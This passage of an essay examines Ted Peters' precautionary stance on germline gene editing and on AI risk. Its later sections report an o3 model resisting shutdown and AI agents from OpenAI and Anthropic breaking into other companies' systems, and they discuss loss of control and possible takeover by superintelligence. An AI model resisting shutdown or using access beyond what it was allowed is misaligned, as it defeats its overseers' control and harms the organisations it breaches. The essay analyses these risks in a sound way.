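The advice to "proceed with caution" does not specify when to stop or how long to wait. In the CRISPR article, Peters considers a similar complaint from critics, that the precautionary principle is too vague. He answers that the principle was never meant as a formula for making decisions, and that it is valuable because it encourages a cautious attitude and closer scrutiny. He also asks for more clarity about what the principle requires, and adds that telling reasonable caution from recklessness "should not be all that difficult".

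He is more definite about gene drives, such as one that would stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria. He reports that some advocates of precaution want testing in phases, where researchers move on only when they have evidence about the likely results. That would at least give researchers points at which they could stop. But he recommends judging case by case instead of making a rule, and never says how much risk would be too much.

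Ormond and colleagues, writing for several genetics societies, were more specific in the same year. For the time being, they opposed any germline editing that led to a pregnancy, but they supported laboratory research on embryos. Before clinics tried germline editing, they wanted a compelling medical reason, evidence to support its use, an ethical justification and a public process for hearing those affected. These conditions also leave room for judgement, but a regulator could reject an application for failing one of them.

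A deeper difficulty is that some of the evidence Peters wants can come only from edited people and their children. He wants to wait until scientists understand the long-term effects, and he asks for research into them, but animal studies and laboratory embryos can supply only part of the answer. However long everyone waits, the first families will have to go ahead without the knowledge Peters wants them to have. Stammers, also writing for the Berkley Center, cites critics of a report by Britain's Nuffield Council who thought it would accept voluntary follow-up of the children in place of formal clinical trials. The children could not have agreed beforehand to the editing or the follow-up.

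### Germline editing in 2026

Most official opinion still opposed germline editing when He Jiankui made his announcement. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (Brokowski, 2018) compared 61 statements by governments, societies and other bodies. More than half rejected heritable editing, and another 11% rejected it for the time being. Of 96 countries with relevant policies, 70 prohibit the use of modified embryos, according to *Just do it?* by Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group that opposes the practice.

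In June 2026 Tangermann reported, in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Somatic treatments are already helping patients, but those patients can still pass the disease to their children, according to *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*, on the news site KSL. The success of these treatments may therefore increase demand for germline editing.

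South Africa's health research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes a meeting in Pretoria in October that began a wider consultation. Peters has asked for this sort of public discussion on a worldwide scale. Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson went further in a medical journal that month, calling for standards with credible international oversight before anyone uses the technique in a clinic, as Fingerlakes1.com reported in *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). Peters found enforcement lacking in 2019, and enforceable rules would provide it.

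Arthur Caplan, whom Peters counted in 2017 among those advising caution, has since questioned one of the main reasons for waiting. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026), on Bioengineer.org, reports that he and Peter Sykora think new ways of reversing edits undermine the long-standing prohibition on germline editing. If these methods work, Peters could no longer assume that a mistake would be beyond correction by the time it appeared. But they would protect later generations better than the first edited child, who might already be ill before anyone knew the edit needed reversing.

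## Artificial intelligence and how much of the fear Peters accepts

### Joy's warning

Peters cited Bill Joy's warning, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000), in his 2017 article on CRISPR and listed it in the references of *Artificial Intelligence versus Agape Love* (2019). Joy grouped genetic engineering with robotics and nanotechnology because the products of all three might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an altered organism or a robot that builds robots could go on multiplying after its makers had lost control of it. Victor Frankenstein has much the same fear in Orkney. Joy thought people might have to give up some lines of research.

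Joy groups genes and machines together because both could copy themselves. Copying takes no intelligence, since even a virus can do it. People who fear AI also worry that a machine might outthink those trying to stop it.

Peters himself applies his 2018 essay to that worry in *Cybertheology and the Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Superintelligence* (2024), where he discusses the "Frankenstein complex", the fear in Isaac Asimov's stories that robots will turn on their makers. He cites the essay when he writes that such fears "are not unfounded but are deeply embedded in the human psyche". Between 2018 and 2022, though, he wrote mostly about people who hoped for too much from AI.

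### Superintelligence as a false saviour

The companion chapter, "Artificial Intelligence, Transhumanism, and Frankenfear", is thirty pages long, five times the length of the Frankenstein essay. It belongs to Peters' collection *AI and IA*, whose title pairs artificial intelligence with "intelligence amplification", meaning technology that would make people smarter, such as a chip in the brain. One fairly ordinary threat in the chapter is upheaval in work, which doesn't require machines to escape human control because employers would deliberately replace workers with robots. Molhoek and Peters say in their research brief that the chapter used the word "Robotcalypse" for this upheaval, and they add that economists fear the loss of 800 million jobs to robots by 2030.

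The publisher's description of Peters' later volume *Ia and AI* (2024) recommends "a healthy dose of Frankenfear, that is, caution" in response to extravagant utopian promises. "Frankenfear" here means scepticism about those promises, and Peters' 2019 articles are sceptical in the same way.

The promises come from transhumanists, above all the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He expects people to cross a threshold he calls the Singularity around 2045. They would build a machine more intelligent than themselves, which would design a better one, and so on until machines controlled the further growth of intelligence and everything else. Kurzweil also expects people to copy their minds into computers and live as long as they like.

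In *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian* (2019), Peters replies that the computers of the day were not intelligent at all. They could not use context to work out what an ambiguous word meant, and they had "no agency; no setting of goals or embracing of values". Chatbots now routinely use context in this way, but the lack of goals is more relevant to whether anyone should be afraid. Peters also disputes Kurzweil's reason for calling machines beyond the human level "inevitable", which is that evolution is heading towards greater intelligence and technology continues in that direction.

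By 2024 Peters had found more technical support. He cites Erik Larson, who thinks forecasters argue in a circle because they take for granted the intelligence needed to build a general intelligence. He also quotes Mounir Shita, an AI researcher, who compares the expected leap to "sprinkling a little magic" on algorithms. These complaints are fair, but they don't show that the forecasts are wrong, since engineers have often built things before anyone had a good theory of why they worked.

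Peters' theological objection would stand even if superintelligence arrived as predicted. He compares transhumanists to the Gnostics, religious groups of the early Christian centuries who believed that knowledge would free the soul. Christians answered that the human problem is sin. Someone who knows what is right can still choose evil, so the fault is in the will, and more intelligence would not fix it. It would also create more opportunity for "perversion, exploitation, and violence". In *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* (2022), he says that intelligence "has no built-in moral compass", and he ranks love above it.

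This argument is better than the doubts about feasibility, and a reader can accept most of it without the theology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Peters cites, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. But Bostrom found this alarming, because if intelligence brings no morality with it, a superintelligent machine could be far more dangerous than the enthusiasts expect. Peters could set that conclusion aside in 2019 because he thought such a machine unrealistic.

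One passage in the same article seems inconsistent with Peters' defence of gene editing. He writes that belonging to *Homo sapiens* is "plenty good enough" and that nobody needs to climb the Tower of Babel by amplifying intelligence. He seems to be criticizing the hope that technology will bring salvation rather than the technology itself, since he says elsewhere that year that people should be grateful for any benefits AI research brings. He is clearer in *Creating an AI Co-Creator?* (2023), which includes an interview with Philip Hefner, who described humans as created co-creators. There Peters denies that building machines more creative than themselves would make people gods, because they would still be transforming what already exists, and only God creates from nothing. He therefore doesn't consider AI any more of a trespass than genetics.

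### Blackford's objection

The philosopher Russell Blackford had answered an earlier article by Peters on transhumanism. In *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*, on the Metanexus website, he complained that Peters and others were repeating truisms, and called it "foolishly condescending" to think most transhumanists didn't know them. In a piece for IEET, a technology ethics institute, he added that a transhumanist could hold Peters' general position, so that position could not be a criticism of transhumanism. He agreed that nobody can be sure how people will use a new technology, but thought prophets of doom should remember that as well.

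Peters' own writings give Blackford some support. The 2019 article quotes Bostrom's definition of transhumanism, which includes the study of technologies that threaten human civilization. Molhoek and Peters report that Kurzweil, Peters' chief example of a utopian, signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Peters (2020) came close to conceding the point when he wrote for a transhumanist website. He warned that sin might turn technology to destruction long before any utopia, then said that "a realistic transhumanist zeal" would be great.

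Blackford's objection does not address the argument about sin. A transhumanist can admit every danger Peters lists and still think that better minds would eventually fix what is wrong with human beings. Peters thinks only divine grace could do that. This is a real disagreement, but it is about salvation and would not help anyone decide which machines are safe to build.

### From doubt to alarm

In 2023 Peters signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In *AI Warning* (2023), on the website Patheos, he quoted with alarm the letter's question about whether people should risk losing control of their civilization. He then told his readers to worry about "Human malice. Not AI malice." He meant hackers, political liars, gangsters and the designers of killer robots, and he proposed law as the remedy.

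But Peters ended the post with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, the same comparison Briggle had made in 2017. The apprentice means no harm, and Peters warned that this time no master would come home and there would be "no repair service to call". So he already worried about loss of control, even while telling people that the danger lay in human wickedness.

Molhoek and Peters sound more alarmed in places in the 2025 revision of the research brief. They write that a machine takeover of human institutions, which once sounded like fantasy, is now "looking realistic to experts in the know". They are reporting the experts' view, and their own seems less settled. They later say that machine learning has not produced intentionality "to date", and they quote Herzfeld's doubt that computers will start thinking as people do for many years, "if ever". They also see a problem with alignment, the effort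 to make AI follow human goals or values, because an AI under perfect human control would be very useful to a criminal who controlled it.

Peters treated the subject as a security matter in *Does Superintelligence Scare You?*, written for AI and Faith. He summarized a proposal by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and two colleagues, under which any state that sought a monopoly of power through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The threat would work like nuclear deterrence. Peters also wanted international guardrails, agreed in advance for the common good.

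In May 2025 Peters co-signed a letter from Christian leaders to President Trump. The signatories wanted powerful AI tools to cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They said they did not want the AI revolution to slow down, only to accelerate responsibly. Two years earlier Peters had signed a letter asking for a pause. The two letters are compatible if tools and autonomous machines are different, but a company can use the same model as either, depending on how much it lets the model do unsupervised.

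Peters explained his signature that November in *AI and Public Theology* (2025). "Stop development before a monster gets loose!" he wrote, which is stronger than anything he had said about embryos. He had advised caution on germline editing, but he wants development of uncontrollable superintelligence stopped, though better evidence could remove his objection. He also welcomed a statement, signed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 91,000 others, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories would lift the ban only if scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

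He saw "no sign yet of a Frankenstein monster" in the same post, but thought he saw the beginnings of an AI ego. Palisade Research, a nonprofit laboratory, had found OpenAI's o3 model refusing to shut down when ordered. That is weak evidence of an ego. A system at work on a task may resist being switched off simply because it cannot finish the task afterwards. It is better evidence against a remark of Herzfeld's, "we can always pull the plug", in which Peters took comfort in *Will AI Develop Selfhood and Disobedience?*

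### The break-ins of 2026

By mid-2026 Peters was using the image of a tiger escaped from the zoo instead of Frankenstein's monster. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson*, on his Substack, he wrote that an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that Anthropic's Claude had broken into three other companies, and that both developers had reported the incidents themselves. He asked whether it was time for higher fences, and quoted a petition from people in the industry asking the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

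Peters calls the OpenAI agent "an aggressive predator on its own", which suggests that it has an appetite, but the break-in is not evidence of one. An agent might break into a company because something there would help it finish a task that a person gave it. That would still be worrying, but neither of the options Peters offered in 2023, human malice and AI malice, would explain it, because nobody involved need be malicious. He could still look for sin in earlier decisions, such as those made by technology companies. He and Molhoek quote two journalists' warning that these companies may repeat social media's mistake of "prioritizing growth over safety".

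Peters moves within a paragraph from the break-ins to whether new autonomous agents might demand rights and whether humans might have to give up their dignity to a superior intelligence. In the same post, Arvin Gouw, the geneticist who edited the CRISPR book with him, gives a good reason for going more slowly.

Gouw responds to Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Judaism, who describes AI as the chief accomplishment of transhumanism and transhumanism as a plan to make humanity obsolete. He objects that she treats AI, enhancement, transhumanism and posthumanism as one process, which makes AI seem bound to lead to enhanced humans, then to posthumans and finally to extinction. Doctors who use AI to diagnose cancer are not replacing the species, and an implant that lets a paralysed person move is a treatment. Gouw points out that Tirosh-Samuelson criticizes transhumanists for thinking progress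 inevitable, yet presents destruction as almost equally inevitable. He would rather ask who owns AI, who benefits from it and who bears the risks.

His warning applies only partly to Peters, who disputed Kurzweil's claim that the process was inevitable. But Peters tends to treat all AI news as news about posthumans, even a stolen database, which is a security problem whether or not posthumans ever exist.

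In the next post of the series, *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente*, Peters writes that transhumanists "enthusiastically greet" the tiger's escape, which is unfair to the transhumanists who signed the warning about extinction. He also asks whether Claude is becoming a superintelligent posthuman self and answers "Not yet". He will not risk the dignity of each human person on what he calls a transhumanist bet. That is a reasonable position on what people might one day owe to machines, but it doesn't address how to keep an AI agent out of other companies' computers.

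### Whether the myth discredits the fear

People told stories about creatures that turn on their makers long before anyone built a computer. The fear of AI may be justified even if it grew out of those stories. Dismissing it because of where it came from would be what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A bridge may be unsafe, for example, even if a man fears it only because of a nightmare.

The origin of a fear can matter in a more limited way. If people would have been just as frightened of a harmless machine, their fear is no evidence that this machine is dangerous, and somebody still has to inspect it to find out. The same caution applies to Peters' 2024 sentence, in which he describes the fears as "not unfounded" and also deeply embedded in the psyche, because a deep fear can still be baseless.

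Peters makes a stronger case about genes, because he also argues against the belief behind the Promethean myth, that nature is sacred and will punish intruders. That argument has little bearing on artificial intelligence. Peters said that no reduction in risk would satisfy people who accept the myth. The people who signed the statement on superintelligence named the conditions that would satisfy them, so by his test their fear is not Promethean.

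Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls it preposterous that AI systems would decide to exterminate humanity as a nuisance, and says that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty. That may be true, but a company that loses its data to an AI intruder suffers the same loss however intelligent anyone judges the intruder to be.

### Genes and agents

Peters advised proceeding with caution on gene editing. An edited gene may cause unforeseen harm, but it has no goal and will not look for a way around a safeguard, whereas an AI agent may do so if the safeguard keeps it from finishing its task.

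Peters might answer that machines have no goals of their own. He said so in 2019, and the brief still denied them intentionality in 2025. In the 2024 article he treats setting and pursuing goals as the mark of intelligence, and finds it even in simple organisms that seek food and avoid harm. An agent on a task falls in between, because a person sets the goal but the agent chooses many of the steps, and the danger can lie entirely in those steps. When Peters interviewed Hefner, Hefner preferred to ask whether a robot functions like a human rather than whether it is one, and remarked that a dog trained to fetch a beer from the fridge is still a dog. Safety depends on how the machine functions, though whether anybody is "home" in the computer still matters to the question of dignity.

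Peters' advice on genes also depends on scientists having a safe place to learn. He can tell them to proceed because they can study embryos in the laboratory while the clinics wait. AI developers may not have such a place, because an agent that can break into another company's systems might also break out of a test. Caution about AI therefore has to start earlier, with whether a developer can contain a system well enough to test it. Joy's worry about things that multiply also applies here. A program can be copied in minutes, while an inherited edit spreads over human generations, so caution about AI may also have to work faster.

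AI is the easier case in one respect, because a company can withdraw a model that behaves badly, which is impossible with a child. This advantage lasts only while people can still shut the model down, and withdrawing a model does not undo harm it has already done.

The Wingspread version of the precautionary principle would require developers of superintelligence to show that they could control it before they built it, which is roughly what the signatories of the 2025 statement want. As with gene editing, some of the evidence may come only from the machine itself. Doctors could at least learn from the first edited children and stop, but if the first uncontrollable machine were as capable as Peters' experts fear, people might discover the danger too late to stop it.
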